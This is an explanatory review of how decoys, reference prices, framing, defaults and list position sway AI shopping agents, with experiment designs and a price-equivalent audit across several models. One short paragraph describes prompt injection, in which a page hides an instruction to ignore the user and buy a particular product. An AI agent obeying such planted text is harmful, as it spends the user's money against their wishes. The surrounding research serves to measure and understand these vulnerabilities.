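# Decoys, anchored prices and framing in the choices of AI browsing agents

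## What browsing agents do and what counts as a choice bias

A browsing agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by reading web pages and acting on them, through clicking, typing and buying. Someone who wants a television under $600 can have an agent open shops' pages, compare the products and place the order. These are mostly the same pages that people read, and retailers designed them for people. They include "was" prices, bestseller badges, preselected extras and sometimes decoys, which are products offered mainly to make another product look better. Researchers have studied how these techniques affect human shoppers for about half a century. Whether they also influence a language model spending a user's money is a newer question.

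Agents already shop, though not very well. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test in which the payments company Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. They succeeded about 57% of the time. The two best, running on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, succeeded 82% of the time. To succeed, an agent had to draw out needs that the shopper (another agent) had not mentioned, then buy a product that met them. The test measures competence, so it would not detect an agent that found two suitable televisions and chose the more expensive one because of how the shop displayed it.

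Retailers also disagree about how much access to give AI agents, and Amazon blocks outside ones, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Shopify, by contrast, now lets agents update a shopper's checkout and place the order once the buyer confirms it, according to Southern's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (2026).

### From page to purchase

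The agent works in a loop. Software around the model, known as the harness, captures the current page and passes it to the model. The model reasons about the task and chooses an action, the harness performs that action in the browser, and the loop repeats with the resulting page. *SimGym* (2026), a system that runs simulated shoppers through live online stores, adds a step in which the agent records its reasoning, actions and errors in a session memory. Unlike a model that answers a single question, a browsing agent has to decide when to stop looking. One SimGym agent had to buy a premium collectible miniature, with a persona that favoured luxury materials and a moderate amount of browsing. It passed over several budget collections, found a suitable product at $33.18 and went to checkout, reasoning that it had no need to browse further.

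Agents differ in the form in which they receive a page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) sorts them by whether they read mainly a screenshot, the page's underlying structure (its HTML code, or the tree of elements that the browser builds from it) or the accessibility tree, an outline of roles and labels such as "heading", "link" and "button". *TimeWarp* (2026) shows one encyclopedia front page in all three formats. The HTML is full of tags, the accessibility tree is a short list of labelled links, and the screenshot is what a person would see. The format also determines how the agent acts. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that when the model reads text, the harness numbers each element and the model gives the number of the one to click. A model that reads a screenshot works out the screen coordinates instead. Many agents combine the two methods.

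These details matter because a cue can influence the model only if it reaches it. A crossed-out price in red type is conspicuous in a screenshot but may look like any other number in an accessibility tree. The order of viewing also matters. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026), the agent starts at the top of the page with a window of 1280 by 1200 pixels and scrolls 600 pixels at a time. It compares the products in view with those it saw earlier and clicks to choose one, so it may choose before seeing the bottom of the page.

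Most research on how language models choose has used a much simpler setup, in which the researcher types the options into one prompt and the model replies with its pick. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, point out that a bias found that way may not carry over to a browsing agent. On a real page, the model has to perceive the cue, retain it through several planning steps and then act on it. A browsing agent may also spend money on a bad choice before anyone can review it, whereas a person reading a bad recommendation in a chat can still reject it.

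### Standards of consistent choice

Calling a choice biased requires a standard, preferably one that does not depend on knowing what the user ought to like. Decision theorists therefore check whether choices are consistent with each other.

If a shop lists the same kettle at $30 and at $34, with the same delivery date and warranty, the $34 listing is a dominated option, meaning that it is worse on at least one attribute and better on none. Nobody should buy it. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in their 1986 report *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call the rule against choosing dominated options perhaps the most obvious principle of rational choice. They also show how easily people break it when the dominance is hard to see. They asked 150 people to make two choices side by side: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of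 losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every case. When the experimenters presented the options already combined, everyone chose correctly. Online shoppers have to do similar addition whenever a delivery charge appears only at checkout.

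The next standard concerns what happens when a shop adds a product. Suppose that 60 of 100 shoppers choose headphones A and 40 choose headphones B, which is odds of three to two. The shop then adds headphones C, and 20 shoppers want those. If the odds hold, A keeps 48 buyers and B keeps 32. This condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Liu, in *The Alternative Dependent Focal Luce Model*, defines it through the ratio of the two choice probabilities, which must be the same in every set that contains both options. The best-known model of choice, due to Duncan Luce, has the property built in. It gives each option x a positive value v(x), and the probability of choosing x is

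p(x) = v(x) / (sum of the values of all the options on offer).

The probabilities of A and B have the same sum in the denominator, so their ratio is v(A)/v(B), and a third product cannot change it.

A weaker condition, regularity, requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. If all 20 buyers of headphones C came from A, the odds would shift but regularity would still hold. If A's buyers rose from 60 to 65 after C was added, both conditions would fail.

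Equivalent descriptions should also lead to the same choice. A shop can state that 95 of every 100 buyers kept a vacuum cleaner, or that 5 of every 100 sent it back. Both sentences state the same fact, so a shopper who would buy after reading one should buy after reading the other. Tversky and Kahneman call this principle invariance. Their test of equivalence is whether the person choosing would agree, on reflection, that both descriptions state the same problem.

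Not every violation is a mistake, and the condition on odds has the most exceptions. If C is nearly identical to A, it will reasonably take most of its buyers from A. A third option can also carry information. The essay *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* describes a choice between a £10 bet that 1 + 1 = 2 and a £30 bet that the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. The safe £10 bet looks better, but if a third option disclosed that the number is 71 × 83 × 173, switching to the £30 bet would be sensible. So a shift in choice counts as a bias here only when the change on the page gives the agent no information relevant to what the user wants. On real shop pages, it is often unclear whether this is the case.

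### Decoys, anchors and frames in people

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) ran the founding experiment on decoys as marketing research, reported in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose between options in six categories (cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets), with two attributes for each option. In one version of the beer problem, one six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality score of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a score of 70. Neither dominates the other, because the first is cheaper and the second is better. If a third beer is added at $1.80 with a score of 40, the first beer dominates it by being better at the same price. The second does not, because it costs more. The third beer is a decoy, the first is its target (the option a seller wants chosen) and the second is the competitor.

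Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time, but adding one raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. This is the attraction effect, and it violates both regularity and the condition on odds. The innocent explanation above predicts the opposite, because a decoy resembles its target and should take buyers from it. The experimenters made each product the target for a different group of students, to rule out the possibility that one product was simply more popular. The effect was smaller when the same students chose twice, two weeks apart, with the decoy present only the first time. The target's share was then 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues suspected that students were repeating their earlier answers.

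Researchers dispute how far this carries over to real shopping. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) found the effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They note that some later teams failed to reproduce it in people, but that it returns reliably when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. One of those features seems to be describing the options with numbers. The effect tends to disappear when people taste the drink, or see a photograph of the hotel room instead of a quality score. An agent that reads a page as text gets nearly everything as a number or a label, which is closer to the 1982 questionnaire than what a human shopper usually sees.

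Anchoring concerns judgement more than choice. An anchor is a number, seen before or during a judgement, that pulls the judgement towards itself. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, judge whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The experiment is convincing because participants could see that the number was irrelevant to the question. A reference price, the "was" or list price shown beside the price actually charged, is a less clear case because it may be arbitrary or may be decent evidence of what the product usually sells for.

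A framing effect is a change in choice caused by restating the same facts in other words. The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to pick one of two programmes against it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die under the second. In the first group, 72% chose the first programme, compared with 22% in the second group.

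### Nudges and hidden instructions

Decoys, reference prices and wording are part of a page's choice architecture, which is how it arranges, words and prices its options. A nudge is a change to that architecture that shifts choices without removing options or materially changing incentives. A 20% discount is not a nudge because it materially changes the price, but an inflated "was" price beside an unchanged price can be one, whether or not it is honest.

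The simplest example is the default, an option selected in advance that stands unless the chooser changes it. Halimeh and colleagues built a small online grocery in which one of two products in each category was sometimes already ticked when the agent arrived. Other agents saw a label that marked one of the two products as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The experimenters included both because they seem to influence people in different ways. Keeping a ticked box takes no thought, and defaults work best on people who don't think about them, so a default is an automatic influence, or Type 1 nudge. A satisfaction label is a reflective influence, or Type 2 nudge, because it works only if the shopper reads it and gives it some weight.

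The distinction comes from dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, intuitive mode and a slow, effortful one. Halimeh and colleagues use it only to describe agents' behaviour and do not claim that a language model contains two such systems. The distinction still suggests that if an agent reasons for longer before it acts, a ticked box should influence it less, but a satisfaction label might influence it more, because the agent has more chances to consider the label. Reflective nudges also make the word "bias" harder to apply. A shopper with no other information is right to prefer the product that other customers liked. In the experiment the label was arbitrary, and each product carried it for half the agents, but an agent in the shop could not know that.

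Prompt injection is a different problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page, such as an instruction to ignore the user and buy a particular product. The attack succeeds if the model obeys. This is a security failure, and a defender can at least try to detect and remove the hidden text. An ordinary nudge has no such text to remove, because the decoy is a real product at its real price, the return rate is true, and the agent encounters such information during normal tasks.

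### Why agents might resist, and why they might not

Several explanations of these effects in people appeal to human limits. Defaults work partly because weighing the alternatives is tiresome. Huber, Payne and Puto suggested that decoys might work the same way. Comparing the target with the decoy is easy and comparing either with the competitor is hard, so a shopper who wants to be done chooses the target. A language model does not get tired or impatient, and it can compare every pair of products on a page with little computation. Some researchers have argued, on evidence from earlier models, that language models are more economically rational than people.

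However, a language model learns by predicting text, most of it written by people. That text includes many accounts of shoppers who were pleased with a bargain because of its earlier price, and many advertisements designed to appeal to them. A model can pick up the pattern of those choices without the fatigue that may have produced them. Later training does not reliably remove that pattern. Halimeh and colleagues cite work in which training on human preferences made models more inclined to agree with a user's stated views, and other work in which models went along with a majority that was wrong. Some explanations of the human effects also don't require the chooser to be tired or human. Huber, Payne and Puto also proposed that a decoy stretches the range of an attribute, so that a 20-point gap in quality looks smaller when the scores run from 40 to 70 instead of from 50 to 70.

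## How the effects are measured

There are plausible arguments both for and against the idea that a badge or a decoy shifts an agent's choices, so it has to be tested by experiment. In the basic experiment, researchers give the agent two products that a shopper would have no reason to choose between, add a cue to one of them, and count how often the agent picks it. Most of the work goes into ruling out other explanations for the count.

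### Setting up a fair comparison

If the headphones with a best-seller badge are also the better ones, a high choice rate doesn't show whether the badge had an effect. One solution is to match the products. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) used pairs of headphones and coffee machines with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and with descriptions of nearly equal length. In one pair, both headphones cost $129.99 and had 4.4 stars from 4,400 ratings. A language model scored the headphone descriptions for nine kinds of persuasive wording, and an author read all twelve pairs. However, the model passed a sentence with an environmental message that later turned out to command a premium.

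The alternative is to assign cues at random, as Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) did in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They took eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories and generated 500 versions of the results page per category. In each version, they shuffled the positions, assigned badges at random and changed every product's price, rating and review count by random amounts. Better products were therefore no more likely to get a badge than worse ones. This design keeps the products realistic and covers many cues at once, but separating their effects requires a statistical model.

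The cue must also be the only thing that changes. A sentence of praise makes a description longer, and an agent might favor products with longer descriptions. Buecheler and colleagues checked for this by giving the rival product a dull sentence of about the same length, which mentioned an identification code printed on its housing. But the dull sentence made Jev, a model that outputs choice probabilities instead of text, less likely to choose the rival, so the effect of praise looked larger when measured against that sentence than against no sentence.

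Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different choices, and experimenters run it many times. Repetition shows how consistent a model is on the products tested but gives no information about other products, so researchers should calculate uncertainty over products as well as runs. Buecheler and colleagues, who tested six pairs of headphones, do this by drawing six pairs at random from those six, with some repeated and some left out, and recalculating the result. They repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, though they warn that it may be too narrow with only six pairs. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, used 50 pairs, in a shop that the agents browsed.

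*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how counting only runs can mislead researchers. To test whether language models favour their own text, Żatuchin re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between a person's description of an item and one written by one of the five. Calculated from individual choices, the effect was nearly four standard errors from zero, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. But results differed between pairings of writer and chooser far more than the randomness of individual choices could explain. When he treated the pairing as the unit, chance alone would have produced an effect that large about one time in seven. More runs would not have helped much. By his calculation, a similar study with five models and 200 choices per pairing would detect a five-point effect 66% of the time. Raising the number of choices per pairing to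 3,000 would increase that to 85%, as would using eight models instead of five.

### Why picking the first item looks like indifference

Suppose an agent always picks the first product listed. If the experimenter always lists the product with the cue first, the agent picks it every time and the cue seems to work every time. To prevent this, experimenters use counterbalancing, which gives each option every position and every cue equally often. With two products there are four arrangements: the cue can go on product A or product B, and that product can come first or second. Over 100 trials, the product with the cue comes first in 50, and the agent picks it only in those 50. It scores 50%, the same as an agent that chooses at random, even though it would give every sale to the seller listed first.

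A weaker habit of choosing by position also pulls the score towards 50%. If an agent chooses by position 40% of the time and picks the product with the cue in 80% of its other choices, that product scores 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%, so a strong cue looks moderate. Żatuchin had position data for 27 runs from January 2025, mostly involving models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Position determined the choice for a median of 40% of items per run, and for as many as 84%. The direction of the habit also varied, with the first text picked 92% of the time in one run and only 11% in another.

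Researchers can detect position bias by showing each pair of products in both orders. If an agent picks the same product both times, it has chosen by content, but if it picks the same position, it has chosen by position. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the stability of a choice under this swap position consistency, and notes that position bias is strongest when the options are close in quality. Experimenters match the products as closely as they can, so these experiments tend to produce position bias, which they then have to control for.

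Ten options can be ordered in too many ways to test them all. *CCD-Bench* (2025), which had 17 models choose among ten culturally distinct answers to a dilemma, used a Latin square, a set of orderings in which each option appears in each position equally often. The models still favoured the first position. One option received 15.6% of its choices when it was listed first, compared with the 10% expected from an even spread. The Latin square spread this advantage equally among the options but did not remove it.

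### The price-equivalent audit

A choice rate shows whether a cue works but gives little idea of how much it is worth. To measure that worth in money, Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of the product with the cue until the agent chose it only half the time. They called this premium the cue's price-equivalent.

Each trial put two product cards in a prompt and asked the model to say which one it would recommend to a customer, answering only "Left" or "Right". The cue was one sentence at the end of one product's description. That product cost 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 or 26% more than its rival. Each category had six product pairs, and each pair had 24 trials at every premium, six in each of the four arrangements. Testing one cue in one category therefore usually took 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials, and the whole audit took 113,472.

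The experimenters ran every test on GPT-4o, the reference model, and a shorter set on GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Amazon's Nova Micro. They collected most of the data in July 2026 and published the audit in October.

For the formal definition, let S(g) be the probability that the model chooses the product with the cue when that product costs g per cent more. This is an average over the product pairs and over the four arrangements, each with a weight of one quarter. The price-equivalent is

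PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ },

where "inf" means the smallest premium that satisfies the condition. The experimenters tested only eight premiums, so S(g) rarely equals one half at any of them. They find the two neighbouring premiums between which the share falls through one half and draw a straight line between them. If the share is S₁ at premium g₁ and S₂ at the next premium, g₂, then

PE = g₁ + (g₂ − g₁) × (S₁ − ½) / (S₁ − S₂).

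As an invented example, suppose that a model chooses the product with the cue 62% of the time at a 12% premium and 44% of the time at an 18% premium. The share falls by 18 points in total and reaches 50% after falling 12, which is two thirds of the way. Two thirds of the six-point gap between the premiums is 4 points, and adding that to 12% gives a price-equivalent of 16%.

The audit cannot always find the premium at which the model stops preferring a product. If the model still prefers the product at a 26% premium, the audit gives only a lower bound on the cue's price-equivalent. If the model avoids the product even at equal price, the price-equivalent is zero or less. The audit did not test the product at a lower price than the alternative, so it cannot measure how strongly such a cue repels the model.

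### The ceiling on choice rates

When GPT-4o chose between headphones at the same price, six of the tests produced a choice rate of at least 95%. Anyone comparing those rates would conclude that the cues were about equally strong. Their price-equivalents ran from 1.6% to 21.4%, as five of the six show:

| Sentence added to one product | GPT-4o's choice rate at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
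| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |

The remaining test compared the 10,000-customer claim with the dull sentence of equal length. The result was 10.6%, so most of the claim's effect came from its content.

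When two products were otherwise identical, GPT-4o chose the one that mentioned a serial number 99% of the time, though no shopper would pay for a serial number. Even a trivial difference can decide such a choice, and a rate near 100% leaves no room for a stronger cue to score higher. More trials would only measure the same rate more precisely. A price difference gives the model a reason to choose the other product, and the serial number stops having an effect when the product that mentions it costs about 2% more.

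Choice rates can also rank the strength of cues incorrectly. At equal price, agents chose the option with a favourably worded return rate 72% of the time, compared with 95% for the option with a stock warning, but the return-rate wording had the larger price-equivalent, at 22.3%.

Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev separately on 30 September 2026 and found the same ceiling. For four of the headphone cues, Jev chose the product with the cue in every equal-price trial, although the cues' price-equivalents ranged from 1.5% to 16.6%. The ceiling is therefore not limited to models that answer in text.

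A price only solves the problem if it competes with the cue in the same choice. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested price and cue separately, using GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. A well-known skincare brand nearly always beat an invented one when the listings were otherwise the same. One experiment measured how often claims of clinical evidence reversed this, and another measured how often a discount did. They then calculated that a 15.3% discount would match the claims' success rate. But the smallest discount they tried produced most of the effect and larger ones added little, so a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the matching discount. There was also a ceiling effect again, since the claims succeeded 99% of the time with Gemini.

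### Separating the cue from the price

A high price-equivalent can mean that a model cares a great deal about the cue or that it cares little about price. In the simplest model that Buecheler and colleagues consider, the share choosing the product depends on δ − λg, where δ is the cue's pull and λ is the model's sensitivity to price. The share reaches one half when the two terms cancel, so

PE = δ / λ.

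If a cue affects two models' choices equally but one model is half as sensitive to price, the cue's price-equivalent is twice as high for that model.

A control for price alone therefore used two identical products with no cue and varied only the price gap. At a gap of 10%, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each chose the more expensive product 1% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B never did, and GPT-4o mini did 35% of the time. Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time at gaps of both 10% and 80%, so it almost ignored price. It also preferred products with the stronger best-seller claims at more than double the price, but this is weak evidence that the claims influenced it strongly, because price mattered so little to its choices. GPT-4o's high price-equivalents are more informative, because the cues had to overcome its strong preference for the cheaper product.

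The control is more useful for identifying models like Nova Micro than for explaining differences among the rest. Claude Sonnet's price-equivalent for the expert recommendation was 1.6%, compared with GPT-4o's 19.8%. Buecheler and colleagues attribute Claude's low figure to its price sensitivity, but GPT-4o was at least as sensitive in the control. It is more likely that the recommendation influenced Claude less, since Claude chose the recommended product less often at equal price (75% against 100%). Researchers also can't simply divide out a model's price sensitivity, because it changes when a cue is present. GPT-4o's fitted response to price was more than three times as steep in the control as with the 10,000-customer claim.

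### What a place in the list is worth

The same control also measures the effect of list position as a price premium. In trials where the more expensive of two identical products came first, this is the premium at which the model's rate of choosing it fell to half. It was 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, and at least 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B. Choice rates at equal prices would not have shown these differences, because all seven models almost always took the first product. The shop usually controls the order of the list, unlike a best-seller claim, which a seller can write.

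Allouah and colleagues used a different method and got far higher prices. They fitted a standard model in which each product's chance of being picked depends on the sum of its advantages, with a coefficient for each feature. The ratio of a feature's coefficient to the price coefficient determines the price increase that would cancel the feature's effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient was 1.224 for being in the top row of the page and −1.623 for the logarithm of price. The price multiplier is therefore exp(1.224/1.623) = 2.13, so a seller could charge about 113% more in the top row than in the bottom row without losing sales. The figure was 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect of column position differed between models, with GPT-4.1 favouring the far left and Claude the middle two.

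Part of the gap between 1% and 113% probably comes from the products. When two items are otherwise identical, a 2% saving is the only difference an agent can act on. When eight listings also differ in brand, rating and reviews, it takes a larger change in price to offset a good position. The models and layouts also differed. The fitted model can express the effect of a badge or a position as an equivalent change in price, but it could not represent an attraction effect even if the agents showed one, because it is mathematically the same as Luce's model of choice and so assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

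The price-equivalent of a cue also depends on the product's position. GPT-4o's price-equivalent for the stock warning was 6.1% when the product with the warning came first and 0.9% when it came second. The average of those is 3.5%, but the audit reports 1.6%, because it averages the choice rates first and then finds the price difference at which that average crosses one half. If a model never chooses the product in second place, the average rate cannot exceed one half, even if the model always chooses it in first place. The reported figure therefore describes the cue's effect in a shop that lists products in random order, and it may not match the effect in either position.

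### When a shift is an error

An experiment can show that a cue caused a choice without showing that the choice was wrong. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) distinguish the options on offer from the frame, which is anything observable that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options.

List order usually fits that definition, unless the shop ranks by quality. A best-seller badge often does not, because it may be evidence of quality, like the satisfaction label in the online grocery. GPT-4o's choices depended on what such claims meant. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from coffee experts had a price-equivalent of 21.6%, compared with 1.9% for one from audio experts. A badge's price-equivalent combines the value of its information, which varies by buyer, with the effect of its presentation, and the audit cannot separate the two.

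Reframing restates a fact without adding new information, so a shift in choice is easier to criticise, but two objections remain. The first comes from Sher and McKenzie (2006), who argue in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* that logically equivalent descriptions can support different inferences, because a speaker's choice of words can itself convey information. For example, a seller who writes that 5 of every 100 buyers returned a vacuum cleaner, rather than that 95 kept it, may be admitting to a problem.

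The other objection is that a buyer may have no definite preference that the wording could change. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, describe someone who thinks the first of two attributes matters between two and three times as much as the second. That person should prefer scores of (5, 5) to (4, 6), but has no settled preference between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5), so choosing differently between those two when the description changes is not a mistake.

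This second objection has little force in a price test with matched products. When the product with the flattering wording costs 12% more than a rival with the same specifications and rating, it is a dominated option, and uncertainty about how to weigh attributes cannot justify buying it. This does not hold if the wording reveals something about the product, which remains possible.

In one test without persuasive cues, Allouah and colleagues showed models eight listings that were identical except that one cost 1% less. GPT-4o failed to pick the cheaper one 25.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4.1 and 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. These failures are about as close to clear mistakes as shopping choices get, although some models gave reasons, such as suspecting that the lower price was a display error.

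### Limits of the audit

The audit used six product pairs per category, so its figures depend heavily on which products were included. For the 10,000-customer claim, GPT-4o's price-equivalent was 12.9% overall, but 10.0% on one pair of headphones and above 26% on another. Rewording the question without changing its meaning moved the overall figure between 10.2% and 17.7%. Buecheler and colleagues advise readers to trust the broad ranking of cues rather than the exact percentages. Both categories are household electronics, so the figures may not apply to hotels or flights.

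The models saw two complete product cards and gave a one-word answer, without doing any browsing. The stock warning had a weak effect, but only one warning sentence was tested, and another might have a stronger effect. Most of the models were already old or small when they were tested. This includes GPT-4o, which most of the detailed findings depend on.

The format of the page may matter as much as the model. When the experimenters gave Jev the same headphone cards as structured data instead of ordinary text, the effect of the 10,000-customer claim on its choices rose from the equivalent of a 2.0% price difference to that of a 10.8% difference. When the cards were in a single screenshot, GPT-4o chose the first product in every equal-price trial, so the experimenters could not measure the effect of a more attractive photograph.

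## Decoy options

A decoy adds a third product to a choice without changing the original two. To measure its effect, an experimenter compares how often agents choose the target in two versions of the shop, one with the decoy and one without. A badge or a stock warning changes only one product, so an experimenter can compare that product with a matched one instead.

### Measuring the attraction effect

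Let P(T | T, C) be the probability of choosing the target T when only T and the competitor C are on offer, and let P(T | T, C, D) be that probability once the shop adds the decoy D. The attraction effect is the difference:

AE = P(T | T, C, D) − P(T | T, C).

In an invented example, headphones A cost $20 and have a rating of 4.0, while headphones B cost $30 and have a rating of 4.6. Half the shoppers choose each. The shop then adds a decoy, a third pair that costs $32 and has a rating of 4.5. B is the target because it dominates the decoy, being cheaper and better rated. A does not dominate the decoy because A has a lower rating. With the decoy added, 35% of shoppers choose A, 62% choose B and 3% choose the decoy, so the attraction effect is 62 − 50 = 12 percentage points.

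Researchers also report the change in the odds of the target over the competitor, P(T)/P(C). In the example, the odds rise from 50/50, or 1.0, to 62/35, or about 1.77. In Luce's model they would stay at 1.0 whatever the shop added. Some studies use the natural logarithm of the odds, which treats a doubling and a halving as changes of equal size. In the example, the logarithm rises from 0 to about 0.57.

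The two measures can disagree, because a decoy that takes buyers only from the competitor raises the target's odds against the competitor without raising the target's share. Valkanova and Yordanov use the difference in shares and note that fewer cases will meet this stricter definition.

A shop that sells all three products can profit from a decoy that hardly anyone buys. In the example, 100 shoppers spend $2,500 without the decoy and $2,656 with it, including only $96 on the decoy. Most of the gain comes from people who would otherwise have bought the $20 pair.

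Not every added product is a decoy in this sense. The table shows what five different additions to the same shop usually do to people's choices:

| Added product | Price and rating | Comparison with A and B | Usual effect in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | $32, 4.5 | Worse than B on both counts, better rated than A | B gains |
| Compromise option | $45, 4.9 | Dearer and better rated than both | B gains, because it is now in the middle |
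| Phantom decoy | $28, 4.7, sold out | Better than B on both counts, dearer than A | B gains |
| Similar option | $29, 4.5 | Close to B, but neither dominates the other | B loses buyers to it |
| Inferior option | $35, 3.9 | Worse than both A and B | Little change |

Unlike a decoy, a compromise option is a reasonable purchase for some shoppers. A phantom decoy is a product that nobody can buy, such as a sold-out model that the shop still lists. It is harder to interpret than an ordinary decoy, because selling out may be evidence that shoppers like that sort of product.

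Adding a decoy also changes where the other products appear on the page, so position bias can look like a decoy effect unless the experimenter averages over both orders of the two original products and all six orders of the three products that include the decoy.

### Decoys on a live page

The most direct test on browsing agents is Bösch's *Biased decisions of Large Language Models (LLM)*, a 2025 working paper that the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Economics* published in 2026. It tests computer control agents, which operate a screen as a person would. Halimeh and colleagues, whose team includes Bösch, report that decoys systematically shifted the agents' product choices. They treat this as initial evidence that the decoy effect, known from text prompts, can persist when a model uses a graphical interface.

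Their account gives the direction of the effect but not its size, the models or the number of runs. It therefore supports the claim that decoys can work on browsing agents, but doesn't show how many extra sales a seller would gain. The working paper's date means its original tests used models from 2025 or earlier.

A decoy can easily fail on a live page. An agent that chooses before scrolling down may never see it. A user's instructions can also remove the decoy's influence. If the user asks for the cheapest headphones with a rating of at least 4.5, the agent has a rule to apply and chooses B whether or not the page includes the $32 pair. Decoys should have the most influence when the user leaves the trade-off between price and quality to the agent.

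### Decoys in text prompts

Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring experiment is the most detailed of the text-only tests, but its models, GPT-3.5 and a GPT-4 Turbo preview, are now several generations old. The prompt described a nursing job in which clinical decision-making and patient care mattered equally. Candidate A had 3 years' experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and candidate B had the reverse. The decoy candidate had 2 and 5 years, less than A in both areas but more than B in patient care. The model had to reply with a single letter, so it could not write out any reasoning.

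The experiment covered six jobs and presented the candidates in every order. The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4, though the average rise was larger with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where one qualification was a degree instead of a number of years. When the experimenters gave the decoy the same degree as the target, it raised the target's share with GPT-4 for that job too.

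They then gave the decoy every possible combination of qualifications. When only one of the two original candidates, the target or the competitor, dominated the decoy, the decoy helped that candidate. Decoys worse than both made little difference. If a third option merely confused the model, its effect would not depend so closely on which candidate dominated it, so these results are better evidence of an attraction effect than the six headline results. Phantom decoys (better candidates who lacked a work permit) had a similar but less consistent effect. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect. When they added a candidate with 1 and 8 years' experience, the target became the middle option and its share of choices rose.

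In one variation, the experimenters used "his" or "her" to give candidates a gender. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only if the two shared a gender, although gender had no bearing on the job. This fits Huber and colleagues' suggestion that decoys work through easy comparisons, and extends it to irrelevant features. A shared brand or colour might have the same effect in a shop. GPT-4 did not show a consistent difference, so the explanation may not apply to it.

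Decoys can also arise by accident. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant's old CV, left in a database beside the current one, is a dominated candidate. A shop's equivalent would be last year's television still on sale at a higher price than this year's. They add that applicants who understood the effect could submit a second, weaker CV under another name. A seller could similarly list an inferior version of its own product at very little cost.

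The hiring task is a favourable setting for decoys because it has two attributes with a stated equal weight and an exact trade-off between the candidates. Real products also have photographs, reviews and brands, which make it harder to recognise when one option dominates another. However, in a study of how instruction tuning affects such biases, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) found an attraction effect when models chose between products described by price and quality.

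Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion, in which a decoy lowers the target's share. They found all four effects, though where a third option had to sit to produce each one differed somewhat from where it does with people. The options on offer also changed the models' suggestions and lists of pros and cons, which is relevant to shopping assistants that advise a user but leave the purchase to them. The published abstract gives no model versions or effect sizes. Finding both attraction and repulsion suggests that a seller can't add just any inferior product and expect the target to gain.

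A decoy can affect ratings as well as choices. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) had people and language models judge the credibility of search results about COVID-19 treatments. Larger and newer models were better at telling credible pages from misinformation, but they were also more likely to rate a piece of misinformation higher when a more blatant piece appeared beside it. People showed the same effect, but across fewer topics and conditions. The study did not test purchases, where a buyer must also weigh price, but it suggests that a more accurate model is not necessarily less sensitive to what else is on the page.

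### Models of individual shoppers

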